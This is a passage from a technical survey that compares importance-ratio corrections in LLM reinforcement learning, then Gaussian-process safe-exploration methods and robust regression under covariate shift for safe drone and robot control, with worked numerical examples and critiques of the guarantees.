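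They trained three mixture-of-experts models on school mathematics and averaged the accuracy over five benchmarks, with three runs per method:

| Correction | Bias it accepts, besides ignoring prefixes | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 28.93% | 35.21% | 67.84% |
| None | The whole mismatch | 30.99% | 35.83% | 68.26% |
| Exact token ratio | None | 32.48% | 35.47% | 68.72% |
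| TIS | Underweights tokens above a fixed cap | 31.40% | 36.02% | 69.14% |
| IcePop | Drops tokens with ratios outside a fixed interval | 34.18% | 36.73% | 68.99% |
| GSPO | Almost no correction for long responses | 28.90% | 36.47% | 69.23% |
| CIS | Underweights large disagreements in odds | 34.78% | 37.16% | 69.88% |

CIS had the highest average on every model, but it led the next best method by only 0.4 to 0.7 points, too little to show with three runs that it is better. The ranking of the other methods varied by model. GSPO came second on one and last on another, where it did no better than skipping reinforcement learning. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, using the exact ratio was worse than no correction. Yu and colleagues' measurements on a trained model suggest why the exact ratio can do badly. Its average square was above 20, so the usable fraction of the tokens was only about 4%.

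Where a method introduces bias seems to matter more than how many tokens it truncates. With a fixed cap of 1.13, TIS truncated about as many tokens as CIS, but average accuracy on Qwen1.5-MoE fell to 8.9%. Raising the smallest weights gave even lower accuracy, 6.0%, although ratios below 1 contributed only 0.04% of the variance.

### When the ratio makes a difference

Some experiments suggest that developers could drop the importance ratio. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, separated the ratio's two roles in GRPO, as a weight on the gradient and as the trigger for the clip. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model, with two updates per batch, on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Removing the weight had almost no effect on stability, while removing the clip made training unstable.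 One GRPO variant stayed stable without the clip for the 300 steps they ran.

Zhang and colleagues also found that with one update per batch, the ratio is always 1, so the clip never acts, and GRPO eventually collapsed. The alternative they propose ignores responses to which the model already gives a very high average probability. It stayed stable in that case and elsewhere matched GRPO with about 18% less training time. They acknowledge that its gradient is biased toward the old policy.

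Their data were at most a few updates old, so the ratios had little to correct. Li and colleagues used the same puzzle but left the generator unchanged for all 40 training steps. A 0.6-billion-parameter model started at 8.2% accuracy and reached 46.5% when trained on fresh responses. When trained on stale responses without a ratio, it fell to 0.2%. With truncated token ratios it reached 20.9%, and adding centring raised this to 32.0%. Centring subtracts the average push that the generator's distribution gives the model at each prefix. When the responses were fresh but came from a quantised model, centring alone reached the full 46.5%. A ratio is therefore more useful against old weights than against a steady software error, at least in these short runs with 64 test problems.

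It is still unclear how steady that error is. Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AIS*, report that the mismatch from low-precision generation changes during training, and 40 steps may be too few to show this. Results for the corrections also differ. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) built a system without the mismatch and found that corrected training came close to that system in the setting it tested. In the experiments in *Beyond Precision* (2026), corrections sometimes only delayed a collapse.

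Li and colleagues link the failure of token ratios to a drop in effective sample size. In a test with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and a generator using outdated weights, the effective sample size fell below half the batch at step 11. The model began to diverge from on-policy training at that step, and by step 30 the gap was 152 times the usual difference between two on-policy runs. They propose copying the current weights to the generator whenever the effective sample size falls below half the batch, which prevented the collapse in their tests.

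This diagnostic counts tokens separately, so it can report a high usable fraction even when the weights of whole responses are useless. With a second moment of 1.04 per token, as in the braking example, the usable fraction is 96% for individual tokens but about 10⁻¹⁷ for responses of 1,000 tokens.

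## Estimating a safe region with Gaussian processes

A bad landing can destroy a drone, so engineers have to judge whether a state is safe before the drone visits it. They do this by estimating a safe region, a set of states or controller settings in which they predict that the robot will meet its safety requirement. The robot explores only inside this region, and engineers enlarge it as data come in. Each enlargement extrapolates, so it requires an assumption about how the unknown function behaves where there are no data. A Gaussian process (GP) expresses this assumption as a kernel.

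### Safe now, and safe from now on

A drone half a metre above the ground and descending at 4 metres per second cannot avoid crashing if its motors can slow it by at most 5 metres per second squared, because it needs 4²/(2 × 5) = 1.6 metres to stop. From that height, it can stop in time only if it is descending at 2.2 metres per second or less. If an unknown force from the air reduces the available braking to 4 metres per second squared, the limit falls to 2.0 metres per second.

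A useful safe region therefore contains only states from which the robot can stay inside the region forever. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) calls such a region a feasible zone and defines it as a set of state–action pairs. Every state in the zone must satisfy the constraint, and every pair must lead to a state that also has an action in the zone.

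A robot on sand or ice cannot predict exactly where an action will take it. For such settings, *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) requires that a new state be safe, that the robot can return from it to the starting region, and that the robot can reach it through states that are also safe and allow return. The method uses a GP to learn which states are safe, but assumes that the probabilities of each movement are known and that the robot always has a safe action in the starting region.

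### The safe-set rule

Let f(x) be the safety margin when an engineer changes a controller setting by x from its present value. A setting is safe if f(x) is above a threshold h. A GP treats the unknown values of f as jointly normal, with a kernel k(x, x′) that gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. With a prior mean of zero and readings y that have noise variance σ², the posterior mean and variance are

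m(x) = c(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

s(x)² = k(x, x) − c(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹c(x)

where c(x) lists the covariances between x and the recorded inputs, and K contains those among the recorded inputs. The rule calls x safe when

m(x) − b s(x) > h

for some chosen number b of standard deviations.

The formula for s(x) does not include the readings y, so a surprising reading moves the mean but does not widen the band unless the engineer also refits the kernel. Far from the data, m(x) and s(x) return to their prior values. If the prior mean were three standard deviations above the threshold, the rule with b = 2 would classify every setting as safe before the first test.

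Suppose instead that the prior mean is 0, the prior variance is 1 and the threshold is 0. The engineer uses the squared-exponential kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/(2L²)), where the length scale L is roughly the distance over which f stays similar. She tests the present setting, x = 0, and gets a noiseless reading of 1. Writing r for exp(−x²/(2L²)), the formulas give m(x) = r and s(x) = √(1 − r²). With b = 2, the rule requires

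r > 2√(1 − r²), so r² > 0.8, so |x| < L√(ln 1.25) = 0.47L

For other values of b, the safe radius is L√(ln(1 + 1/b²)), which is 0.32L for b = 3 and 0.10L for b = 10. If she tests the setting at 0.47L and measures 1 again, the safe region extends to 1.08L on that side.

If she had set the length scale to 2L, where L is the correct value, the first reading would have given her a radius of 0.94L, twice the correct radius. Under the correct length scale, the mean at that distance is 0.64 and the standard deviation is 0.77, so a setting there has a 20% chance of being unsafe, compared with 2.3% at the correct radius. A single reading contains no information about the length scale, so she could not detect the error from it. More readings would let her estimate the length scale, but they all come from inside the region, and f may change faster outside it, as the air's push does close to the ground.

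### SafeOpt

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) built the rule into SafeOpt, an algorithm that looks for the best setting without testing an unsafe one.

1. The user supplies a finite list of settings, a kernel, the threshold h, a limit C on how steeply f can change (a Lipschitz constant), and a seed set of settings already known to be safe.
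2. For each setting, SafeOpt calculates the interval m(x) ± b s(x) and keeps only the part that also lies in all earlier intervals for that setting. Let l(x) and u(x) be the lower and upper ends.
3. A new setting x′ joins the safe set if some setting x already in it has l(x) − C|x − x′| ≥ h.
4. Within the safe set, SafeOpt finds the possible maximisers, whose u(x) is at least as high as the best l(x), and the possible expanders, which would make at least one new setting safe if f(x) turned out to equal u(x).
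5. It tests whichever of these has the widest interval, updates the GP and returns to step 2.

With C = 2/L, the single reading of 1 would certify settings up to 0.5L away, close to the 0.47L from the GP rule. Sui and colleagues point out that one can also use the GP rule without the limit on steepness. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) does this to tune a drone's controller, and *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes a version with a separate GP for each safety requirement.

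Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every test is safe and SafeOpt eventually finds a setting almost as good as the best one it can safely reach. It may never find a better setting that lies beyond an unsafe region. In simulations, SafeOpt very rarely tested a setting whose value fell below the safety threshold, while an ordinary optimiser did so repeatedly. These simulations were the most favourable case for SafeOpt, because the functions were drawn from the GP it assumed and its kernel was therefore correct.

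### How large b has to be

The proof requires

b² = 2B + 300γ_t log³(t/δ)

where t counts the tests, B is an upper limit on ‖f‖² and γ_t measures how much t readings can reveal about f. The norm ‖f‖ is the measure of roughness from kernel ridge regression, and it depends on the kernel. Even if γ_t were only 1, b at the tenth test would be about 211 for δ = 0.05. With that b, the reading of 1 in the example would certify a radius of only 0.005L.

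People who use SafeOpt therefore set b to 2, 3 or 4. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found that every implementation they knew of relied on a shortcut like this, which voids the guarantee. They ran SafeOpt with b = 2 on a random function, giving it the correct kernel and a valid limit on steepness. In 2,862 of 10,000 runs, it tested at least one unsafe setting.

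The function's norm of 10 helps explain the result. According to *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023), SafeOpt is guaranteed to be safe with noiseless readings if b is an upper bound on ‖f‖. The guarantee would therefore need b to be at least 10, even without noise. In the worked example, b = 2 covers every function with a norm of at most 2.

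Newer theory gives a much smaller b for noisy readings: the limit on ‖f‖ plus a term calculated from the data. Fiedler and colleagues use it in a version of SafeOpt that keeps the guarantee. But an engineer has no obvious way to derive a limit on ‖f‖ from what she knows about a drone. If she chooses too long a length scale, ‖f‖ may be infinite. For example, the curve exp(−x²/(2L²)) has a norm of 1 for the kernel with length scale L, but an infinite norm for the kernel with length scale 2L. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of such algorithms in practice while they depend on a limit on ‖f‖.

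Fiedler and colleagues propose certifying settings as safe using only the limit on steepness and an allowance for noise. An engineer may know from physics how fast a force can change, but she can't safely estimate the limit by experiment, because she would already need it to know which experiments are safe.

In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) estimate the norm instead. They generate many random functions that agree with the readings so far, and use a high value among their norms as the limit. A limit that is too low can lead to unsafe tests, and one that is too high can stop exploration early. Their proof assumes that the norm of the true function is a random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the generated ones. This assumption is also hard to check, because the generated functions depend on ranges the user chooses.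 They tested the method in simulation and on a real inverted pendulum.

### Learning a region of attraction

SafeOpt treats each test as separate, but a drone's present state determines its next one. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016) deals with this by estimating a region of attraction, the set of states from which a given controller brings the robot back to an equilibrium such as hovering. In one dimension, the state x changes at the rate a(x) + g(x), where a(x) is the physical model under the controller and g(x) is the residual dynamics, which a GP learns from data.

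The method needs a Lyapunov function V(x), which is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, like the energy of a swinging pendulum. Along the robot's path, V changes at the rate

V̇(x) = V′(x)[a(x) + g(x)]

Suppose this rate is negative everywhere in the set {x: V(x) ≤ c} except at the equilibrium. A robot that starts in this set can never leave it, because V would have to rise. V keeps falling until the robot reaches the equilibrium, so the set lies inside the region of attraction.

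Since V̇ is linear in g, the GP for g also gives a mean and a standard deviation for V̇. Berkenkamp and colleagues look for the largest c such that, at every grid point in the set,

V′(x)[a(x) + m(x)] + b|V′(x)|s(x) < −Cτ

Here τ is the grid spacing and C is an upper limit on how fast V̇ can change between grid points. Close to the equilibrium, V̇ is too near zero to satisfy this margin, so the user must supply an initial safe set there. The robot then measures at whichever state in the region has the largest s(x), and the calculation starts again.

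For example, if a(x) = −x and V(x) = x², the bound on V̇ (ignoring the grid margin) is negative whenever |m(x)| + b s(x) < |x|. The region can therefore grow until the possible error in the physical model is as large as the controller's pull toward zero.

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a simulated inverted pendulum with a mass of 0.15 kg, whose motor was too weak to recover from angles beyond 30 degrees. The controller's model left out friction and underestimated the mass by 0.05 kg. The initial safe set covered angles up to 5 degrees. The region calculated from the faulty model included states from which the pendulum would fall. After 100 measurements, the learned region lay inside the true one and was smaller partly because of the margin Cτ.

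The experiment is encouraging, but the theorem does not cover it, because Berkenkamp and colleagues set b to 2 throughout instead of using the value from the proof. They also assume that some other method can move the robot to each chosen state while keeping it inside the region. Because they fix V in advance, the estimate must be one of the sets V(x) ≤ c. If those sets are round and the true region is long and thin, the estimate will miss much of the region.

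### Many dimensions

SafeOpt and the region-of-attraction method both check a list of points that grows exponentially with the number of variables. The pendulum experiment used a grid spacing of 0.002, which is 500 points per unit of length. At that spacing, a unit square needs 250,000 points, and a six-dimensional unit cube would need about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) avoids such grids by searching along one line at a time.

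A line search makes the calculation manageable but leaves most of a large space untested. In the worked example, one reading certifies a radius of 0.47L. If each reading certified only its own neighbourhood, an interval of length 10L would need 11 readings, and a six-dimensional cube with sides of 10L would need at least 17 million. The true number for the cube is smaller because readings reinforce one another, as the second test in the example showed, but it is still more than a robot could collect.

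### Methods from 2026

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, draw a number of complete dynamics models from the GP and accept a policy only if it meets a tightened safety limit in all of them. If one of the sampled models is close enough to the truth, the policy is safe on the real robot too. For a robot with d state variables, they prove that one of M samples is within ζ of the true dynamics everywhere, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

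M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−d(B²/2 + φ(ζ))))

where B now limits the norm itself and φ(ζ) grows as the required accuracy becomes stricter. Even if φ(ζ) were zero, B = 2 and δ = 0.05 would require about 160 samples for two state variables and about 80 billion for the twelve that describe a drone's full motion.

Vignola and colleagues say that far fewer samples are enough in practice, and report safe exploration in simulation and on a real robot. For high-dimensional problems, they replace the GP with an ensemble of neural networks. The GP proof does not apply to an ensemble, whose members can all make the same error. Their definition of safety is weaker than SafeOpt's because it limits only the expected total cost of an episode. If a crash has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01, a policy that crashes in one episode out of a hundred counts as safe.

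Yang and colleagues study how far safe exploration can go. Their model uses limits on steepness instead of a GP and gives a set of possible next states for each state and action. A state-action pair belongs to the feasible zone only if all of its possible next states do. More data shrink these sets, which enlarges the zone, and a larger zone gives access to more data. Their algorithm alternates between refining the model and enlarging the zone until neither improves. They prove that once the zone is the largest its model allows, it cannot grow unless data from inside it reduce the uncertainty outside it, and that this requires some assumption of continuity. Finding the best model exactly is intractable, so they approximate it. They report no violations on standard control tasks.

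*Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combines a GP with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which computes the states from which some sequence of controls keeps the robot out of danger for a given time. The calculation depends on how fast the best control can move the robot in the safer direction. The method replaces this unknown speed with a lower bound, the GP's mean minus b standard deviations, so the resulting set is cautious if the GP's bands contain the true dynamics.

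To choose b, they draw 1,000 functions from the GP's posterior and record the largest number of standard deviations by which each differs from the mean on a grid of states and controls. In their first test, the bands completely contained 90% of such functions when b was 4.73, and 50% when it was 4.26. With the usual b = 2, the bands would almost never have contained a whole function.

Their second test shows how much the kernel matters. From the same 50 noiseless readings of a system with smooth polynomial dynamics, the squared-exponential kernel recovered 92.4% of the true safe set, and a kernel that allows rougher functions recovered 57.0%. An older method that uses only a limit on steepness recovered 11.4%, even though Oh and colleagues gave it a limit calculated from the true dynamics. None of the estimated sets included unsafe states, but on rougher dynamics the squared-exponential kernel's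 estimate could have.

The guarantee does not fully cover this second test either. It requires calculating b over the whole grid, which had 100 million points even with only two state variables and two controls. Oh and colleagues used a random 10,000 of them. They also fitted the kernel's length scales to the data and treated them as known, so the stated probability does not account for the kind of error in the worked example.

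| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt (Sui and colleagues) | No unsafe test, with probability at least 1 − δ | Safe seed set, correct kernel, known limits on ‖f‖ and steepness, bounded noise |
| Estimated norm (Tokmak and colleagues) | No unsafe test, with a chosen probability and confidence | Safe seed set, correct kernel, light-tailed noise, a true norm typical of the random functions |
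| Region of attraction (Berkenkamp and colleagues) | Estimate lies inside the true region, with probability at least 1 − δ | Known equilibrium, Lyapunov function and initial safe set, correct kernel, known limit on ‖g‖, bounded noise, safe access to test states |
| Sampled models (Vignola and colleagues) | Expected cost within the limit in every episode, with high probability | Correct kernel, known limit on the norm, Gaussian noise, enough samples, a first policy that is safe under every initially plausible model |
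| Feasible zone (Yang and colleagues) | No violation at any time | No randomness, continuous dynamics, an initial model whose sets contain the true next states |
| Reachability (Oh and colleagues) | Estimate lies inside the true safe set, with posterior probability at least 1 − Δ | Dynamics drawn from the GP, known kernel settings, noiseless readings |

The probabilities in the table have different meanings. SafeOpt's 1 − δ is a probability over the noise in the readings, and it holds for every fixed function that meets the assumptions. The 1 − Δ for reachability is an average over the dynamics that are plausible under the GP given the data. However small Δ is, it gives little assurance about a drone whose dynamics are unusual for that GP. An engineer who doubts the kernel can use robust regression to get a different kind of error bound, or test the finished region by sampling starting states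 from it.

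## Bounding a robot's error under covariate shift

The GP methods base their uncertainty estimates on a kernel, so they can be overconfident if the kernel is wrong. In *Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control*, Liu and colleagues use the density ratio instead. Their model falls back on a cautious baseline prediction in regions where a planned flight will spend far more time than past flights did. They then convert the model's possible error into a tube around the planned trajectory that the robot should stay inside. The design is sensible, but the proof has gaps, and the algorithm they tested does not use the bound they proved.

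### States flown and states planned

For a drone moving vertically, Liu and colleagues write

m q̈ + m g − c_T u² = d(q, q̇)

where q is the height, q̇ and q̈ are the velocity and acceleration, m is the mass, g is gravity, and c_T u² is the rotors' thrust for a control input u. The engineer knows everything on the left. The residual dynamics d, here the extra push of the air near the ground, she has to learn. The controller uses her estimate d̂ to cancel the push, so only the error d − d̂ disturbs the drone.

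The source distribution consists of the states the drone has already flown through. The target distribution consists of the states on a single proposed trajectory. In their 2019 preprint, Liu and colleagues explain that they do not use every unseen state as the target because a model robust over so large a set would be too conservative to be useful. After each flight, the new states join the source, and the engineer can consider a slightly bolder trajectory.

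### A game against the worst case

The method comes from *Robust Covariate Shift Regression* (2016), which criticises reweighting as "highly extrapolative". It sets up a game between two players. The estimator chooses a distribution P(y|x) for the force at every state. An imaginary adversary then chooses the distribution Q(y|x) that the force follows, and tries to make this loss as large as possible:

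E[−log (P(y|x)/P₀(y|x))], with x drawn from p_t and y from Q

P₀ is the baseline prediction, which the engineer fixes in advance. The adversary must choose Q so that the averages of certain features Φ(x, y) under Q, taken over the source states, match the averages recorded in the log to within a tolerance λ.

An estimator that repeats the baseline has zero loss relative to it whatever the adversary does, so the best worst-case relative loss is at most zero. If the true force satisfies the constraints, the estimator that minimizes the worst-case loss therefore has an expected log-loss on the target no higher than the baseline's.

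At the solution both players choose the same distribution. With multipliers θ for the constraints, the adversary maximises, apart from constants,

−∫ p_t(x) ∫ Q log(Q/P₀) dy dx + ∫ p_s(x) ∫ Q θᵀΦ dy dx

Setting the derivative with respect to Q(y|x) equal to a constant at each x gives

P(y|x) ∝ P₀(y|x) exp[(p_s(x)/p_t(x)) θᵀΦ(x, y)]

The density ratio, which is the inverse of the importance weight, appears because the loss is an average over the target distribution while the constraints are averages over the source distribution.

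Suppose the baseline is normal with mean m₀ and variance v, and the features are quadratic in y. The prediction is then also normal. Writing r for p_s(x)/p_t(x),

variance = 1/(2rc + 1/v)

mean = variance × (2rc·m(x) + m₀/v)

where c is a fitted positive parameter and m(x) is what the model would predict without the baseline. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits*, derive the same formulas for a different problem.

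Liu and colleagues use the last hidden layer of a neural network as the features. Training needs no force readings from the target, because gradient steps only have to match the model's averages over the log to the recorded ones. The choice of features still matters, and Liu, Fathony and Ziebart (2017) warn in *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift* that too few constraints can make predictions very certain on much of the source and too uncertain on the target.

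### What the ratio does to a prediction

The table uses a baseline with mean 0 and variance 1, and c = 10. The network alone would predict a push of 3 newtons.

| p_s/p_t | Importance weight | Variance | Share of the prediction from data | Predicted push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 95% | 2.86 newtons |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.33 | 67% | 2.00 newtons |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.83 | 17% | 0.50 newtons |
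| 0 | undefined | 1 | 0% | 0 newtons |

Importance weighting would let a few records with a weight of 100 determine the fit. Robust regression instead relies less on what the data imply about states with that weight. Where the log has no records, it still gives a prediction, but only the baseline.

The baseline distribution therefore has to be wide enough to cover the true push. When r is 0.01, the model predicts 0.5 newtons with a standard deviation of 0.91, so a true push of 3 newtons is 2.7 standard deviations from the prediction. A GP has the same weakness far from its data.

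More flights of the same kind do not directly reduce this variance. Ten times as many slow landings leave p_s unchanged, and c depends on how closely the fitted mean matches the records, not their number. The variance at a new state falls only when the data include flights closer to that state.

How close a planned trajectory must stay to the recorded data depends on the density estimates. Liu and colleagues use kernel density estimation, which replaces each recorded state with a small bump of some width h. Suppose a planned trajectory is parallel to one already flown, equally long, and 0.2 away in the plane of height and velocity. With normal bumps, r along the plan is about exp(−0.2²/(2h²)). With the same c and v as above, the variance is 0.08 for h = 0.2, 0.27 for h = 0.1 and 0.99 for h = 0.05. The width h has much the same role as the length scale in a GP, and an engineer who chooses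 it too large will be overconfident in the same way.

### From the model's error to a tube

The first theorem has two parts. The first limits the mean squared error over the target. With probability at least 1 − δ,

E_t[(y − f̂(x))²] ≤ W × [1/(2RB + 1/v) + λ + 4Aℛ + 3A²√(log(2/δ)/(2n))]

Here f̂ is the predicted mean, W is the largest importance weight, R is the smallest estimated value of r at the recorded states, and B is a lower limit on c. A is the largest difference between any two functions the model could fit, and ℛ (the Rademacher complexity) measures how well these functions can fit pure noise.

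With W = 5, R = 0.2, B = 10, v = 1, λ = 0.01 and A = 3 newtons, 1,000 records give a limit of 6.9 at 95% confidence, or a root-mean-square error of 2.6 newtons, even with ℛ set to zero. If the model could fit the true function, the model's error cannot exceed 3 newtons anyway. With 10,000 records, the limit on root-mean-square error falls to 1.7 newtons. If the target includes states missing from the log, W is infinite and this part gives no limit.

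The second part is about the worst error at any state within a distance D of the records:

largest |y − f̂(x)| ≤ 1/√(2RB + 1/v) + √λ + (L + L̂)D

L and L̂ are the maximum rates at which the true force and the fitted force can change. Liu and colleagues limit L̂ with spectral normalisation, which restricts the size of a network's weight matrices. If both functions change by at most 5 newtons per unit of distance and the plan stays within 0.1 of the records, the error bound is 0.45 + 0.1 + 1, or about 1.55 newtons. At a distance of 0.5, it is about 5.5 newtons.

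The second theorem turns an error in the force into an error in position and velocity. Let ε_m be the largest error of the model, and take a drone of unit mass with controller gains K = 5 and Λ = 2. The controller works on the combination s = velocity error + 2 × position error, which obeys

ṡ = −5s + (d − d̂)

so |s| eventually falls to 0.2ε_m or less. The position error then settles within 0.1ε_m and the velocity error within 0.4ε_m. The combined distance from the plan is at most √(0.1² + 0.4²)ε_m, or 0.41ε_m. For an error of 1.55 newtons, the drone may be 0.16 metres and 0.62 metres per second away from its plan.

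The whole argument links six quantities:

1. The density ratio measures how well the log covers the planned states.
2. Together with the baseline and c, it determines the predicted variance.
3. The variance, the tolerance λ and the distance from the records limit the model's error at each state.
4. The largest of these limits along the trajectory is ε_m.
5. The mass and the gains determine a factor γ, which is 0.41 in the example.
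6. The radius of the tube is γε_m.

If every path inside the tube is safe, the engineer can fly the trajectory. The third step relies on the second part of the first theorem, because the average error can be small even when the error at a single state is large.

### Choosing the next trajectory

The algorithm starts with the baseline as its only model, no data, and a finite pool of candidate trajectories. For each candidate, it predicts the variance at every planned state, takes the largest standard deviation, and multiplies it by a chosen number b. It uses the result as ε_m to calculate the tube. It then discards candidates whose worst path leaves the safe set and picks the remaining one with the lowest cost, such as the fastest landing. The robot flies that trajectory, the algorithm adds the new records to the training set, and the cycle repeats.

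Liu and colleagues tested this on two simulated systems. The first was an inverted pendulum in an unknown wind, which they modelled as quadratic air drag. The pendulum had to follow the angle sin(t) without exceeding 1.5 radians. The candidates were C·sin(t) with C between 0 and 1, the baseline was normal with mean 0 and variance 0.5, and b was 0.5. The algorithm first chose small swings, then larger ones, and the tracking error fell from one round to the next. The density ratio stayed bounded throughout.

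In the second simulation, a drone descended from 1.5 metres and had to touch the ground at less than 1 metre per second. The candidate paths differed in speed and final height, so early flights could stop above the ground. Each path was planned to slow to a stop at its final height, so only tracking errors could cause a hard landing. With a baseline variance of 1 and b = 1, the drone progressed from cautious descents to fast landings and stayed safe.

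Liu and colleagues also ran the algorithm with GPs in place of robust regression. The preprint compares five GPs whose kernels range from optimistic to conservative, and the final version compares multitask GPs, which predict several outputs jointly, with two kinds of kernel. Landing times were shorter with robust regression than with any of the GPs. They attribute this to misspecified kernels, and the preprint shows GP predictions that matched the true force only in a small region.

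This is fair evidence that a GP with a poorly chosen kernel learns slowly, but weaker evidence that robust regression is safer, because the comparison measured landing times, not how often each method crashed. The simulator's "true" force was a neural network trained on real flight data, which may favour a method that fits neural networks. Liu and colleagues say their approach needs much less tuning, but the user still has to choose the baseline, b, the width of the density estimates and the network.

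### Gaps in the guarantee

The largest gap between the theorem and the algorithm is in ε_m. Liu and colleagues say that the proved bound is hard to evaluate, so they substitute b times the largest predicted standard deviation, with b = 0.5 for the pendulum and b = 1 for the drone. If the error is normal with the predicted variance, it exceeds 0.5 standard deviations 62% of the time and 1 standard deviation 32% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% would require b = 1.96, which would make the tube almost four times as wide for the pendulum and almost twice as wide for the drone.

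The appendix justifies the substitution by assuming that the true force is drawn from the predicted distribution. Its inequality limits the chance of an error above √b standard deviations to exp(−b/2), which is 61% for b = 1. The appendix adds these limits across states, so for b = 1 the total exceeds 100% with only two states. The simulated robots stayed safe, so the margins were wide enough for these two tasks, but the analysis gives no reason to expect them to be wide enough for other tasks.

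The tube also has a circularity. The algorithm checks the variance at the planned states, but the robot will visit other states inside the tube, where the model may be worse. If the model's error can change by up to 2 newtons per unit of distance, a consistent radius ρ has to satisfy

ρ = 0.41 × (ε_m + 2ρ)

which gives 2.4ε_m, nearly six times the original tube. If the error can change by more than about 2.4 newtons per unit, no finite radius satisfies the equation with these gains. Stronger gains would narrow the tube, as far as the motors allow. The theorem describes where the error settles in the long run, too, so a robot that starts off its planned path may begin outside the tube.

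The proof of the first theorem contains two faulty steps. Bounding the worst error near the data requires the largest error at any training point, but the proof uses the average predicted variance instead. If a model fits 99 of 100 records exactly and is wrong by 2 newtons on the last, the root-mean-square error is 0.2 newtons. A planned state next to that last record would have an error ten times that.

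The other step uses the inequality (y − ŷ)² ≤ |y² − ŷ²|, where ŷ is the prediction. This holds if y and ŷ have the same sign. If the air pushes up with 1 newton and the model predicts 1 newton downward, the left side is 4 and the right side is 0, so the inequality fails. Both parts of the theorem depend on it.

The theorem also assumes that the training states are independent draws from one distribution. Neighbouring records in a flight log are not independent, and the algorithm chooses each flight based on earlier ones, so the data contain less information than n independent draws would.

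The preprint treats R and B as upper limits on the ratio and on c. That would make 1/(2RB + 1/v) a lower limit on the variance, but the theorem needs an upper limit. The main text of the published version corrects this important error. The published version also omits the preprint's theorem that the algorithm converges to the best predictor in its class. The theorem's condition already included the distance between the current prediction and the best one, so it assumed much of what it was meant to prove.

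### Planning with chance constraints

*Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for Safe Exploration and Learning of Nonlinear Systems*, by Nakka, Liu and colleagues, replaces the fixed pool of trajectories with an optimiser. Their method, Info-SNOC, uses the same robust regression to predict the residual dynamics, then plans a path under a chance constraint, which requires the path to be safe with a stated probability at each moment.

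For an accepted risk of a, the planner keeps the robot's mean position at least √((1 − a)/a) standard deviations from each obstacle. This is enough for any distribution with that mean and variance, normal or not. For a = 0.05 the margin is 4.4 standard deviations, far more than the 0.5 and 1 in the earlier experiments. The planner can minimise fuel or maximise information, which it does by passing through states with a high predicted variance. While the robot moves, a separate safety filter changes its commands if it gets too close to an obstacle.

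Nakka and colleagues tested Info-SNOC on a simulated 17-kilogram spacecraft robot that glides on a flat surface. The unknown part of its motion was simple friction, proportional to speed. The robot began with 40 records from a small safe area and repeated the cycle of planning, moving and learning 15 times. To see how safe the plans were by themselves, they switched off the filter and counted collisions in 1,000 runs of each kind:

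| Plan | Collisions in the first round | Collisions after 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Physical model only, no chance constraints | 699 | 563 |
| Chance constraints, most information | 227 | 107 |
| Chance constraints, least fuel | 51 | 38 |

The chance constraints clearly made the plans safer. The information-seeking plans became safer as the robot learned, but the drop from 51 to 38 for the fuel-saving plans is small enough to be random variation.

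The information-seeking plans still led to collisions in more than a tenth of the final runs, even though a margin of 4.4 standard deviations would fail less than once in 100,000 times at any given moment if errors were normal and of the predicted size. Nakka and colleagues attribute the collisions to errors in the learned model that the plan does not account for, and to large predicted variances, which can require more thrust than the robot has. They therefore relied on the filter during data collection, and the runs they show with it avoided the obstacles. Their safety theorems also assume a limit on the learning error, so they do not repair the gaps in the earlier proof.

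### Later theory and other uses

Guo and colleagues apply robust regression to off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits, which are single-step decision problems. The input is a state and an action, and the output is the reward. If only the policy changes, the ratio is b(a|x)/π(a|x), the inverse of the weight in the section on off-policy data. If the old policy braked hard 1% of the time in some state and the new one always does, the ratio is 0.01. With the numbers in the first table, 83% of the predicted reward then comes from the baseline, so a pessimistic baseline makes the estimate pessimistic.

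They use these predictions both alone and as the model in doubly robust estimators. Across 1,260 simulated combinations of policies and shifts, their estimators beat the alternatives in over 90% of cases when only the policy changed, and in over 72% when the situations could change too. They also prove a finite-sample bound on the bias. However, the estimators measure average reward, so a large error on a few actions matters less than it would for a drone near the ground.

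Other theorists have relaxed the requirement that the importance weights stay below a fixed W. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) shows that least-squares and logistic estimates of the ratio can be as accurate as any method allows, up to logarithmic factors, even when the ratio has no upper limit. The error bound on the target distribution then depends on the ratio's tail. Liu, Fan and colleagues use their truncated weights to derive an error bound for weighted kernel regression, and allow noise with somewhat heavier tails than the normal distribution.

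Both results concern regression methods other than Liu and colleagues' robust estimator, and they still need the source to cover the target.

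## Keeping a robot within the states its data cover

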